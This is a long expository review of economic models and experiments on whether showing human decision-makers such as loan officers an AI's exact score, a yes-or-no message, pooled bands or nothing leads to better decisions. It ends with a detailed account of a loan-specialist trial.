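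The officer who also treats every score above 0.9 as 0.9 has a curve that steepens up to 0.9 and then flattens. If scores of 0.8 and 1.0 are equally common, this officer is right in 88.0% of cases with exact scores and 88.8% when the bank pools them. The officer already treats 1.0 as 0.9, so pooling it with 0.8 strengthens the message for the weaker applicants with little loss for the stronger ones. More generally, according to Agarwal and colleagues, when people underreact most to extreme scores, the best design may show moderate scores exactly and pool the very low scores in one band and the very high scores in another.

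The curve for a weight of 3 starts at 75% when the score is 0.5, dips to about 73%, and then rises. At a score of 0.6, this officer treats odds of 1.5 as odds of 3.4 and overrides files that should have decided the case. If the bank pools scores of 0.4 and 0.6 into one "uncertain" message, the officer relies on the file and accuracy returns to 75%. When the curve dips like this, it is better to pool middling scores and show extreme ones exactly. In this setting, the dip appears only when the weight is above 2. Agarwal and colleagues give another reason for the same shape, that people may put in less effort as the AI becomes more confident.

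### When following the AI would do better

Someone who always follows the AI, saying yes above 0.5 and no below it, is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. Automation, where the AI's score decides the case without a human, has the same accuracy. Wherever V(x) is lower than max{x, 1 − x}, the AI alone would be more accurate than a person who sees its message.

In the table, the officer with a weight of 1/2 is right in 88.8% of cases with a score of 0.9, while the AI alone is right in 90%. The officer does better than the AI at 0.8, and the two are equally accurate at about 0.85. If the bank can automate some decisions, it should let the AI decide when the score is above 0.85 or below 0.15, and show this officer the exact score in between. Agarwal and colleagues show that this combination is best whenever V is convex but falls below max{x, 1 − x} at some scores. The curve they estimated for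 fact-checkers had roughly that shape.

The designer never has a reason to automate if the decision-maker is rational. Someone who understands the message, updates correctly and wants to be right can always copy the AI, so their accuracy is at least max{x, 1 − x}, the accuracy of the AI alone. This holds even when gathering evidence takes effort, because copying the AI requires no effort.

A person can stay above that benchmark without being rational. The officer with a weight of 3 makes many mistakes but never falls below it, because this officer overrides the AI only when the file is very strong, and those overrides are right more often than wrong. Comparing V with the AI's accuracy can therefore reveal underweighting but not, in this setting, overweighting.

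Some mistakes don't show up in the curve. Agarwal and colleagues note that any convex curve that never falls below max{x, 1 − x} could belong to someone who reasons correctly and has some kind of independent evidence. In the illustration, an officer with a weight of 2 has such a curve. This officer loses about two percentage points of accuracy at scores of 0.7 and 0.8, but neither coarsening the score nor automating the decision would recover them.

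The case for coarsening also depends on whether the decision can be automated. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, officers were right in 65% of cases with exact scores and in 68% with the better of the two pooled outcomes. The AI alone would be right in 75% of cases (60% at the lower score and 90% at the higher one), so pooling is useful there only if a person has to make the decision. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point about Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan setting. Officers there know nothing that the AI does not, so the bank would do better by automating the decision, if it were free to, than by sending officers any message.

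### When human and AI evidence overlap

The assumption behind the accuracy curve usually fails if the officer and the AI use the same facts. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a person's own evidence always leads them to the same probability as the AI. If the AI reveals a score of 0.5, the person's own estimate is also 0.5, and they are right half the time. If the AI instead reveals that the score is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, the person can tell from their own evidence which it is and is always right. Both messages imply a probability of 0.5, so V(0.5) has no single value.

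Partial overlap has a similar but milder effect. Suppose "above 50%" covers scores of 0.6 and 0.9, and the officer sees some of the same strengths and weaknesses in the file that the AI has scored. The file will tend to look worse to the officer when the score is 0.6 than when it is 0.9, so the officer can partly infer the hidden score. An officer who sees an exact score of 0.75 can't gain accuracy this way. A bank that measured V(0.75) with exact scores could therefore underestimate officers' accuracy with the band and could reject a coarsening that works.

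Dreyfuss and Hoong raise this objection to the accuracy-curve method. They point out that overlap breaks the assumption whether people update correctly or misweight the AI, and that the evidence overlapped in their loan experiment. They list medical diagnosis, child protection and court decisions as other settings with overlap.

The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment. The correlation between the AI's scores and people's unaided estimates was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Agarwal and colleagues used a curve measured with exact scores to predict how accurate people would be when they saw no score for individual statements. They predicted 67.3%, and the actual accuracy was 68.9%. They suggest that accuracy was higher than predicted probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. Overlap would produce an error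 in this direction, but the error is small. If the human and AI evidence had overlapped completely, the predicted accuracy would have been 73.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, under which accuracy may depend on the whole set of scores behind a message, not just their average. A single curve can then no longer describe people's accuracy, and the best bands are much harder to find. Full disclosure is still best if replacing a coarse message with the exact scores behind it never lowers average accuracy. They found no sign in their data that it does.

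Even the weaker assumption implies that wording has no effect, so "likely true" and "81%" must lead to the same decisions if they cover the same cases. Agarwal and colleagues presented every message as a probability to avoid effects of wording, so their results do not show how people would respond if the same bands were described in words.

The method also works for other goals if V is redefined. When the officer has no residual information, the right decision is always the one the AI's score favours, so a designer might want people to agree with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues plotted how often their fact-checkers did so at each score. That curve was not convex, and the best message without automation was binary, with a threshold of about 0.52. The fact-checkers, who were most accurate with exact scores, would therefore have agreed with the AI most often after a yes-or-no message. This helps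 to reconcile the two theories, although agreement is only a rough measure of accuracy, because it counts following a score of 0.51 as much as following a score of 0.99, even though following the first is barely better than tossing a coin.

### Two ways to read the same "yes"

The theories can make different predictions even when the evidence does not overlap. For example, Reader A, the underweighting officer, sees the same "yes" for scores of 0.80 and 0.99. Pooling these scores raises A's accuracy from 66% to 74% if A averages the beliefs that the two scores would have produced, but lowers it to 26% if A underweights the "yes" as a whole.

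Only an officer who underweights the message as a whole fits the accuracy-curve assumption. The "yes" implies an average score of 0.895, and this officer reaches a belief of 49% and denies the loan after either the "yes" or an exact score of 0.895. An officer who averages beliefs denies the loan after the exact score but approves it after the "yes", although both imply the same probability. A bank that measured V with exact scores would expect this second officer to be 26% accurate after a "yes" in these cases, when the true figure is 74%.

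The two methods give the same answer for someone who weights the score correctly. With reader A's file and a weight of 1, both give a belief of 74%. They differ only when the person makes the kind of mistake that coarsening is supposed to correct.

Neither Dreyfuss and Hoong's assumptions nor those of Agarwal and colleagues are more general than the other's. Dreyfuss and Hoong's weighted-average assumption allows both methods, whereas the accuracy-curve assumption allows only one. But Dreyfuss and Hoong require that a more favourable message always makes approval more likely, and Agarwal and colleagues do not.

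Reader A has just one kind of file. The result is different in size if officers with a weight of 1/2 have the evenly spread files from the earlier illustration. For the same two scores, their accuracy is 90.3% when they see the exact scores, 89.5% when they see only "yes" and average their beliefs, and 88.3% when they see only "yes" and underweight the average score. Pooling the scores lowers accuracy in both cases, but the loss is more than twice as large when officers underweight the average score.

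How the AI displays a band may affect which method people use. In the fact-checking experiment, a band appeared as the average score of the cases in it, which is easy to treat like any other score. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists saw only whether the score was above a stated threshold, and had to work out for themselves what a "yes" implied. Each display may have encouraged the method that the corresponding theory assumes.

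### People who ignore what a message leaves out

Both ways of reading a "yes" assume that the officer knows which scores it covers and how common they are. Many people may not think about this. Suppose a bank shows scores below 0.4 and above 0.6 but leaves the screen blank for those in between. Overall, 80% of applicants repay, but only half of those with a blank screen do. An officer who understands the rule starts from 50% when the screen is blank. If the file contains a blemish that halves the odds of repayment, this officer estimates a 33% chance and denies the loan. An officer who ignores the blank starts from 80%, arrives at 67% and approves the loan.

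*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this difference in a related setting, where an algorithm shows a person a few facts about a case instead of a score or a recommendation. A "naive" person learns only from the facts, while a "sophisticated" person also learns by asking why the algorithm chose them. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two.

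A design that suits one kind of person can fail badly with the other. For example, an algorithm that can show only one of two yes-or-no facts might show the first when the facts match and the second when they differ. A sophisticated person can use this rule to work out both facts from the one shown, but a naive person learns only that one. This hurts naive people more when one fact matters much more than the other. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, an important quantity equals 0 or an odd number B, and a minor one equals 0 or 1. A rule that lets sophisticated people work out both quantities shows the minor one half the time. If B is 9, naive people then make an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always shows the important quantity.

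Showing less can also help a naive person. In another of their examples, put here in terms of houses, a third of houses have only a leaking roof, a third have only a damp cellar, and a third have neither problem. A naive buyer who learns that the roof is sound raises the probability of a damp cellar from 1/3 to 1/2. If the house has neither problem, the total squared error in the buyer's beliefs is then 1/4, compared with 2/9 if the buyer had learned nothing. The algorithm does better to report a problem when there is one and otherwise report nothing. A sophisticated buyer would gain even more from this rule, because they would infer from the lack of a report that the house has neither problem.

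Guo and Spiess also ran a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's value and its other features. Showing the reader all 43 features other than the value left an error of 0.236, on a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1. An algorithm that added features one at a time, until the next would have made the estimates worse, showed a median of 25 features and reduced the error to 0.132. Guo and Spiess attribute the improvement to leaving out features that would have misled the reader. But the algorithm knew each home's reported value and used it to choose what to show. An AI that predicts whether a loan will be repaid doesn't know the answer in advance, so it couldn't select evidence this way.

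Trying to learn from what is missing does not always reduce error. When the algorithm showed at most three features of the real homes, simulated sophisticated readers had an error of 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.249 of naive readers. In artificial data that matched the readers' assumptions about how features vary together, the sophisticated readers' error was only 0.107, compared with 0.275 for naive readers. Guo and Spiess conclude that the real homes did not fit those assumptions well enough. They tested no human readers, so the simulation does not show how often people reason in either way.

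Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers when the designer does not know who will see the message. In a loan system, the bank could print the band's average repayment rate next to the "yes", so officers would not have to work it out from the rule. That would protect officers who don't think about which scores the message covers. But it could also lead officers like reader A to treat the band as a single score and underweight it, which would remove the benefit of pooling.

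## Models with double-counting, reduced effort, fear of blame or different aims

Most of the theory so far concerns people who give the AI's score too much or too little weight. A loan officer can also decide badly because they count the same facts twice, read files less carefully once they see a score, fear the consequences of overruling the AI, or want something the bank does not. Economists have modelled each of these problems. A yes-or-no message helps with some of them and makes others worse.

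### Counting shared evidence twice

Dreyfuss and Hoong simulate correlation neglect in a loan officer whose file overlaps heavily with the AI's evidence. In the simulation, two-thirds of applicants repay. Among applicants with the same outcome, the file and the AI's evidence have a correlation of 0.8, but the officer assumes it is zero. With the numbers they chose, the file is a noisy copy of the AI's evidence, so it gives the officer no additional information.

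Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.60, and the file alone suggests a 40% chance of repayment. The average applicant's odds of repayment are 2, and the file lowers them to 2/3, so the officer treats the file as evidence that divides the odds by three. Dividing the score's odds of 1.5 by three gives a 33% chance, and the officer wrongly denies the loan. If the screen instead shows "yes" for every score above 0.50, applicants with a "yes" have an 88% chance of repayment on average. Dividing the odds by three still gives a 70% chance, so the officer approves the loan.

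This officer follows the message whenever the file alone suggests a chance of repayment between 22% and 89%, and overrides it otherwise. Dreyfuss and Hoong identify when the message helps and when it hurts. The table below gives accuracy figures calculated from their parameters and shows what happens when the true correlation is lower but the officer still assumes zero.

| True correlation | Officer alone | Officer sees the score | Officer sees yes or no (threshold 0.50) | Correct reasoner who sees the score |
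|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9% | 90.8% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 0.4 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| 0.8 | 80.9% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the yes-or-no message recovers almost everything the officer loses by double-counting. At 0.4, the officer still double-counts, but the file contains facts the AI lacks, and the officer needs the exact score to weigh them properly. The score does better than the yes-or-no message by almost a percentage point. At zero, the officer's assumption is correct and Blackwell's result applies.

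The gain at 0.8 is only about one percentage point, and the bank could do slightly better by letting the AI decide, which would be right in 85.5% of cases. But unlike reader A's gain, this one does not depend on how the officer interprets a "yes". An officer whose only mistake is to ignore the overlap reaches the same belief whether they average over the possible scores or treat the message as a single piece of evidence.

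In that simulation, the officer does better with the score than with no AI. But *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that double-counting can make an informative AI worse than having no AI. In its model, a person estimates a quantity, such as a borrower's future income, and tries to minimize the squared error. The person and the AI each see some of a large pool of equally useful clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

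The precision of a source, τ, is one divided by the variance of its error, so a source with more clues is more precise. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H for the person's own evidence, and τ_A for the AI's. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of:

error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by their overlap. For example, if τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, τ_A is 0.5, and the person already has 80% of the AI's clues, the person's error is 0.500 without the AI and 0.528 with it. Someone who reasoned correctly would have an error of 0.493 with the AI, so the AI's information could reduce the error by only 0.007, while double-counting adds 0.035.

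Amin and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's estimate always helps if the overlap is below one-half. Above one-half, it helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which in the example means the AI's precision must exceed 1.2. But at this overlap, once the AI's precision exceeds 1, the AI alone is more accurate than the person, with or without its help. Showing the estimate is therefore never the best choice. It is better to let the person work alone when the AI's precision is below 1 and to automate the decision when it is above 1.

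Improving the AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a better model finds more clues in the same records, the person will already know roughly the same share of them as before. The overlap changes when the AI gets a new kind of data or when people look at different evidence. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

They compare showing the AI's estimate, withholding it and automating the decision, but do not consider a coarse message. Their results still matter for the choice between a score and a yes-or-no message, because a message that works better than the score may still be worse than no message when the AI is weak and the overlap is large.

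### Reading the file less carefully

A precise score could discourage an officer from gathering evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice, chooses how much to investigate, and then acts. The person reasons correctly, but investigating takes effort, and the amount of effort depends on how much uncertainty the investigation removes. The designer cares only about the quality of the final decision.

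AI advice can lead this person to investigate less, but Chen and colleagues prove that if there are only two possible outcomes, the advice never makes decisions worse on average, whatever the stakes. To see why, suppose that the stakes are equal and the officer finds it worth investigating until they are 80% sure either way. A score of 0.60 leads to some investigation, 0.75 to less, and 0.95 to none. The officer is right in 80% of cases at the first two scores and in 95% at the third. They investigate less at higher scores only because the score already provides more of the certainty they need.

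Chen and colleagues compare advice with no advice, but their result also applies to bands. An officer who has seen "yes" is in the same position as an officer without an AI who starts from the band's average score. The exact score is then additional advice, so in this model it cannot lead to worse decisions than the band alone. If scores of 0.60 and 0.95 are equally common, officers who see the exact score investigate the 0.60 cases until they are 80% sure and decide the 0.95 cases immediately, so they are right in 87.5% of cases on average. Officers who see one message for both scores start from 0.775, investigate until they are 80% sure, and are right in 80% of cases.

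Advice can do harm when there are three or more outcomes. In one of their examples, 30% of patients have a mild illness that treatment helps a little, 10% have a severe illness that it helps a lot, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Without an AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding, and the average benefit to patients is 0.364. An AI then identifies every severe case and reports only whether a patient has the severe illness. The doctor treats the severe cases and neither tests nor treats the others, because treatment would harm two-thirds of them. The patients with the mild illness now go untreated, and the average benefit falls to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%. The doctor is still better off, because the saving on tests is larger than the loss in benefit.

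The same could happen in lending if the bank treated late repayment as a third outcome, with different costs from default. Chen and colleagues also show that, in such settings, advice that takes less effort to interpret can lead to worse decisions, so a designer can't assume a simpler message is safer.

Their result for two outcomes depends on how they model effort. The officer in their model can investigate a little or a lot, and investigating more takes more effort. But a file may take about as long to read whatever the officer already believes. The officer in the accuracy-curve illustration reasons correctly, has evenly spread files, and is right with probability 1 − x + x² after reading the file. Suppose this officer reads the file only if it will raise their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

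At a score of 0.60, reading the file raises accuracy from 60% to 76%, so the officer reads it. At 0.70, reading it would raise accuracy only from 70% to 79%, so the officer doesn't read it and is right in 70% of cases. If the two scores are equally common, average accuracy is 73%. If a single message covers both scores, the officer starts from 0.65, reads the file, and is right in 77% of cases.

Pooling scores can help a rational officer when reading a file takes a fixed amount of effort, but a yes-or-no message pools too many of them. If scores are evenly spread, a "yes" for everything above 0.50 implies an average score of 0.75. Reading the file would raise accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, so the officer never reads one and is right in 75% of cases. With exact scores, the officer reads the files of the less certain applicants and is right in 81%. The officer would do better than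 in either case if the bank pooled only a band of uncertain scores, chosen so that the officer still reads those files, and showed the more extreme scores exactly.

### Fear of overruling the AI

A loan officer who approves a loan against the AI's advice may be in more trouble if the borrower defaults than one who approves it with the AI's support. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this concern in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail may fear a public outcry, and a doctor who skips a recommended test may fear a malpractice suit. McLaughlin and Spiess note that loss aversion would produce the same behaviour if people compare their results with what would have happened had they followed the advice.

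In their model, the person reasons correctly and wants what the designer wants, except that a mistake is worse for the person if it went against the recommendation. Suppose the stakes are equal and a default after overruling a "no" feels twice as bad to the officer as any other default. The officer should approve whenever repayment is more likely than not. But after a "no", the officer approves only if the chance of repayment is above 67%.

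The officer therefore follows "no" too often and ignores useful evidence in the file. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible recommendation leads to worse decisions than no AI. They also show that the designer should give the feared recommendation less often, at least when the fear is small. The best threshold for a recommendation therefore generally differs from the one the AI would use if it decided alone. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue for that AI-only threshold without accounting for this kind of fear.

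McLaughlin and Spiess's main proposed remedy is for the AI to make no recommendation when it is least certain. If this creates no default, the officer can use the file freely in the cases where the AI's advice would help least. They prove that some design with a "no recommendation" option always does at least as well as the human alone and the AI alone.

The same remedy applies when the screen shows a score. An officer may treat a score below 0.50 as an implicit "no" and fear overruling it. Withholding scores near 0.50 loses some information but removes that fear in the closest cases. If the officer would not treat the score alone as a recommendation, the bank should avoid printing a recommendation next to it, because that would add pressure but no information.

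In one of their examples, the officer and the AI each see a separate number, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the chance of default is the average of the two. The AI's scores therefore range from 0.25 to 0.75. The table compares accuracy figures calculated for this example when the stakes are equal and the officer feels a default twice as strongly after overruling the AI. The calculations assume that a score below 0.50 creates the same fear as a "no", and that silence creates none.

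| What the officer sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| "Yes" above 0.50, "no" below | 64.1% |
| "Yes" above 0.42, "no" below | 64.8% |
| The exact score | 65.1% |
| The exact score, except between 0.40 and 0.60 | 66.0% |
| "Yes" above 0.55, "no" below 0.35, nothing in between | 66.0% |
| The exact score, without fear of blame | 66.7% |

With a threshold of 0.50, the officer never dares to overrule a "no". The exact score does better because it shows which negative cases are close to the threshold, and the officer can then approve one if the file is good. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 improves the yes-or-no results, but the exact score still does better. Hiding the score only in the middle range recovers more than half of the loss that fear causes when the officer sees the exact score. Replacing the scores outside that range with a plain "yes" or "no" works just as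 well. In this example, then, the yes-or-no message does worse because it makes a recommendation in every case.

All of this assumes the officer's file contains information the AI lacks. If it doesn't, following the AI too often does no harm, and fear of blame could even offset an officer's double-counting.

### Wanting to be right when the AI is wrong

Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, study a person whose satisfaction depends on whether the AI was right as well as on whether they were. The best outcome for this person is to be right when the AI was wrong, because it shows superior judgement, and the worst is to be wrong when the AI was right, because there is nobody to share the blame. The AI and the person each have an independent yes-or-no reading of the case, and the person sees the AI's reading before deciding.

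A person's willingness to accept the AI's answer depends on whether their fear of being wrong alone is stronger than their desire to outdo the AI. If the fear is stronger and makes following the AI twice as appealing as opposing it, the person accepts the AI's answer whenever it has more than a 33% chance of being right. If the desire to outdo the AI is stronger and makes opposing it twice as appealing as following it, the chance has to be more than 67%.

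The first case closely resembles fear of blame, and in it a small improvement in the AI can make decisions less accurate. In one example, 60% of cases have the more common outcome, and the person's own reading is right 80% of the time. When the AI is slightly less than 75% accurate, the person combines the two readings and chooses the more common outcome if they conflict, which gives an accuracy of about 81%. Once the AI becomes slightly more than 75% accurate, the person copies it in every case and ignores their own better reading, so accuracy falls to about 75%.

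A separate mechanism, the wish to outdo the AI, makes people override it too often, even though they reason correctly and know how reliable it is. In the mirror image of the previous example, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person starts to ignore it when their own accuracy rises past 75%. Joint accuracy again falls from about 81% to 75%.

An observer could easily mistake this behaviour for underweighting. But the remedies differ, because the bank could change how it rewards officers instead of what they see. Lagziel and Tsodikovich recommend adjusting rewards and liability. The AI in their model already gives only a yes or no, so they do not compare this with a score. With an exact score, a proud officer would at least know when the AI is almost certain, which is when opposing it is least attractive.

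### When the officer has different aims

Some officers disagree with the bank about what makes a good loan. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies an organisation that designs an AI and, after seeing its prediction, decides whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The person reasons correctly and has useful evidence, but requires a different level of certainty before acting than the organisation does. For example, a bank manager may be more cautious than the bank would like, or a social worker may avoid investigations because they take effort.

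Suppose a bank wants to approve any applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its cautious loan officer requires 70%. The officer's reference check comes back good for three-quarters of the applicants who will repay and one-quarter of those who will not.

At a score of 0.50, a good reference raises the chance of repayment to 75% and a bad one lowers it to 25%. The officer approves applicants with good references and denies those with bad ones, as the bank would, and is right in 75% of cases. At a score of 0.40, a good reference raises the chance to only 67%, so the officer denies everyone and is right in 60% of cases. If the two scores are equally common, average accuracy is 67.5%.

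If one message covers both scores, it implies a 45% chance, which a good reference raises to 71%. The officer then approves everyone with a good reference and is right in 75% of cases. The bank would not benefit from acting without the officer, because the AI alone would be right in 60% of cases at the lower score and 50% at the higher.

The illustration is simpler than Xu's model but follows the same logic. Xu proves that passing the case to a person is worthwhile only if the person's evidence can lead to either decision and the organisation would agree with the decision each time. The evidence must therefore be able to move beliefs by more than the gap between the two parties' cut-offs. She also shows that the most informative AI is not always the best. When it is not, the best AI gives as much information as possible about one outcome and less about the other. Rules that require a human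 in every decision, or the most accurate AI possible, can therefore make decisions worse for some people.

Xu's AI gives only two possible predictions, so her result concerns which mistakes the AI should make, not whether to show a score. Other work on persuasion suggests that two messages may be too few. Guo and Spiess cite a 2019 result by Guo and Shmaya, who found that the best way to influence a person with private information is to divide the possibilities into intervals. The best intervals depend on what the person knows and wants, so the bank has to know both to choose them. If it misjudges how cautious its officers are, it could pool the wrong scores.

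Pooling can also benefit whoever designs the message while making decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025), the designer is the company that provides the algorithm. The company sees a calibrated score and sends advice to a person, who can pay for a closer review before deciding. The two share the losses from mistakes.

Starting a review takes a fixed amount of effort, so the person reviews only when sufficiently uncertain. The company therefore designs its advice around the beliefs at which the person starts or stops reviewing, and has little reason to preserve finer differences between scores. Yang finds that the company may give the same advice for cases on opposite sides of the point where the right decision changes, which distorts the person's choice of which cases to review. The person and the algorithm together can then do worse than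 the better of the two alone, even though the person makes no reasoning errors. Shifting more of the liability to the person reduces the problem.

Yang's result matters for a bank that buys its AI from an outside company. A provider that shares liability may choose bands for reasons other than improving the bank's decisions, and the bank cannot tell from a "yes" alone which cases the provider has pooled.

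### If the only choice is a score or a yes-or-no message

Many of the best designs in these models show only some of the information, such as exact scores for high and low cases and nothing for those in the middle. A bank whose software offers only the exact score or a recommendation cannot use these designs. The table sorts the models by which of those two options performs better in each.

| Problem | Better of the two | What would do better still |
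|---|---|---|
| Officer double-counts and has no residual information | Yes or no, in the simulated example | Automation |
| Officer double-counts but knows things the AI does not | Score, if the overlap is moderate | An AI trained on what officers miss |
| Officer investigates less, and can investigate a little or a lot | Score | Nothing, if there are two outcomes |
| Officer investigates less, and reading a file has a fixed cost | Score, in the example above | One band for uncertain cases |
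| Officer fears overruling the AI | Score, in the example above | Silence when the AI is uncertain |
| Officer wants to outdo the AI | Unsettled | Different rewards |
| Officer has different aims | Depends on the officer's cut-off | Bands chosen for that cut-off |
| Provider has its own liability | Unsettled | More liability for the decision-maker |

The yes-or-no message is clearly better only when officers double-count and have no information beyond the AI's score. A bank can partly check whether this is the case by asking officers to record a judgement before they see the AI's message, then comparing applicants with the same score but different judgements. If the applicants the officers preferred repaid no more often, the officers' judgements added no information to the score. But the bank observes repayment only for loans it granted, so it would learn little about the applicants its officers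 turned away.

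## The loan-approval experiment, where a yes-or-no message beat the score

In theory, a yes-or-no message is most likely to beat a score when the AI knows everything the person knows and the person still relies too much on their own judgment. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this under those conditions, with loan specialists who judged real applications. The specialists made more correct decisions with a yes-or-no message than with the exact score, but only when the threshold was 50%. Even then, the AI alone would have been more accurate.

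### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 3 October to 4 November 2024, with 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States. They averaged 12 years' experience, though only about a third had worked at a bank or credit union. Most came through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed, and 26% came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies.

The applications came from Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show whether each borrower repaid on time. The specialists saw the size of the loan, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and months in their current job. Dreyfuss and Hoong trained an AI on a Home Credit dataset of 300,000 applicants, and it had access to everything the specialists saw. Given one applicant who repaid and one who did not, it would score the one who repaid higher about 79% of the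 time.

After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI. In another they saw the AI's score, an estimate from 0 to 100 of the chance of repayment. In the other three they saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70, in messages such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50".

The specialists earned $0.10 for each correct decision, whether they approved a good loan or denied a bad one, so the AI-only threshold was 50. They knew that 66% of applicants repaid. In most cases they read the application and estimated the chance of repayment before they saw the AI's message. They then gave a second estimate and made their decision.

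### Accuracy in the five conditions

The table shows the results for all 7,450 decisions. The last column compares decisions on the same application, which removes the effect of some conditions having easier applications by chance.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions | Difference from the threshold of 50 | Difference on the same application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% | −6.0 points | −5.7 points |
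| Exact score | 69.8% | −4.0 | −2.9 |
| Yes or no, threshold 30 | 68.8% | −5.0 | −4.0 |
| Yes or no, threshold 50 | 73.8% | | |
| Yes or no, threshold 70 | 66.6% | −7.2 | −5.8 |

Someone who approved every application would have been right 66% of the time, and the specialists did barely better than that without AI. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time.

Dreyfuss and Hoong had preregistered the theory's prediction that 50 would be the best of the three thresholds. The gain over the exact score is statistically significant in both comparisons, but the smaller estimate, 2.9 points, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.6.

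The other two thresholds did worse than the exact score. On the same applications, the threshold of 70 did 2.9 points worse and the threshold of 30 did 1.1 points worse, whereas the threshold of 50 did 2.9 points better. A specialist who follows a "no" at 70 denies applicants with scores of 50 to 70, most of whom are expected to repay. One who follows a "yes" at 30 approves applicants with scores of 30 to 50, most of whom are expected to default. Replacing a score with a yes-or-no message therefore does not by itself improve decisions, and a bank that chooses the wrong threshold could make them worse by as much as it hoped to improve them.

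Dreyfuss and Hoong also report how much of the gap between the specialists and the AI the message closed, but their statements do not match their figures. For the comparison with the exact score, they give 40% in the introduction and more than a third in the results section, but the gain is 4.0 points out of 12.2, or 33%. For the comparison with decisions made without AI, they say the message closed more than half of the gap, but the gain is 6.0 points out of 14.2, or 42%. The estimates from the same applications give about 24% and 40% of the same gaps.

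### How the message changed decisions

The specialists made their first estimates from the file, before they saw the AI's message. Dreyfuss and Hoong plotted each decision against the specialist's first estimate and the AI's score, and found where approval and denial were equally likely.

For someone who combined the two correctly, this boundary was a flat line at a score of about 50. The first estimate made no difference to the correct decision, which confirms that the specialists had no residual information. The boundary for their actual decisions sloped steeply. Specialists who disliked a file approved the loan only if the score was well above 50, while those who liked the file approved it at scores well below 50.

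The specialists therefore gave their own reading too much weight. We cannot tell why from the slope alone, because underweighting the AI and counting the same facts twice both produce it. Most specialists approved loans when their final estimate was above 50% and denied them when it was below, so their mistakes came mainly from how they formed their estimates rather than how they acted on them.

When the screen showed a yes-or-no message with a threshold of 50, the specialists generally followed it if their first estimate was between 40% and 90%, and tended to overrule it outside that range. The officer in Dreyfuss and Hoong's simulation of double-counting follows the message if the first estimate is between 22% and 89%, so the real specialists overruled a "yes" more readily than the simulated officer does.

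The next table shows where the gain came from. It covers about 81% of the decisions made with AI, apparently those in which the specialist gave an estimate before seeing the message.

| AI's score | No AI | Exact score | Yes or no, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34–66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67–100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

The yes-or-no message helped most when the AI's score was in the middle of the range. The specialists were less accurate there with the exact score than with no AI, as Agarwal and colleagues had found with radiologists. Without AI, the specialists approved 67% of the applicants in this range who went on to repay. They approved 58% with the exact score and 73% with the yes-or-no message.

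Double-counting could explain why the exact score did harm. A score of 55 favours approval, but it is below the average repayment rate of 66%, so a specialist who double-counts will hold it against the applicant. A "yes" groups the same applicant with many stronger ones, so the specialist will count it in the applicant's favour.

The yes-or-no message made little difference when specialists already had a low opinion of an applicant. When their first estimate was below 34%, they were right in about 58% of cases with the message and 59% with the score. When it was between 34% and 66%, the message raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

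When the threshold was higher, the specialists approved more of both the "yes" and the "no" applicants, as people should if they understand what each message implies. This suggests they were not simply obeying the word "yes". However, the instructions also differed between conditions. Those for the yes-or-no message gave the threshold and figures on how well that rule performed, while those for the exact score gave the average scores of people who had repaid and people who had not. Some of the gain could come from the figures on the rule's performance, and the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the message itself.

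### Which specialists gained most

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that men and less experienced specialists benefited most from the AI. Their appendix gives simple averages for each group, which do not adjust for application difficulty and leave out about a fifth of the decisions made with AI. The table compares the two estimates of how much the threshold of 50 improved on the exact score.

| Group | Gain on the same application | Gain in simple averages |
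|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Women | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Less experienced | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| More experienced | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 113 people who gave an AI less relative weight | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 36 people who gave an AI more relative weight | −2.7 | −0.3 |

The gender result reverses when the method changes, so it is weak evidence for treating men and women differently. The difference by experience keeps its direction but is small and not statistically significant.

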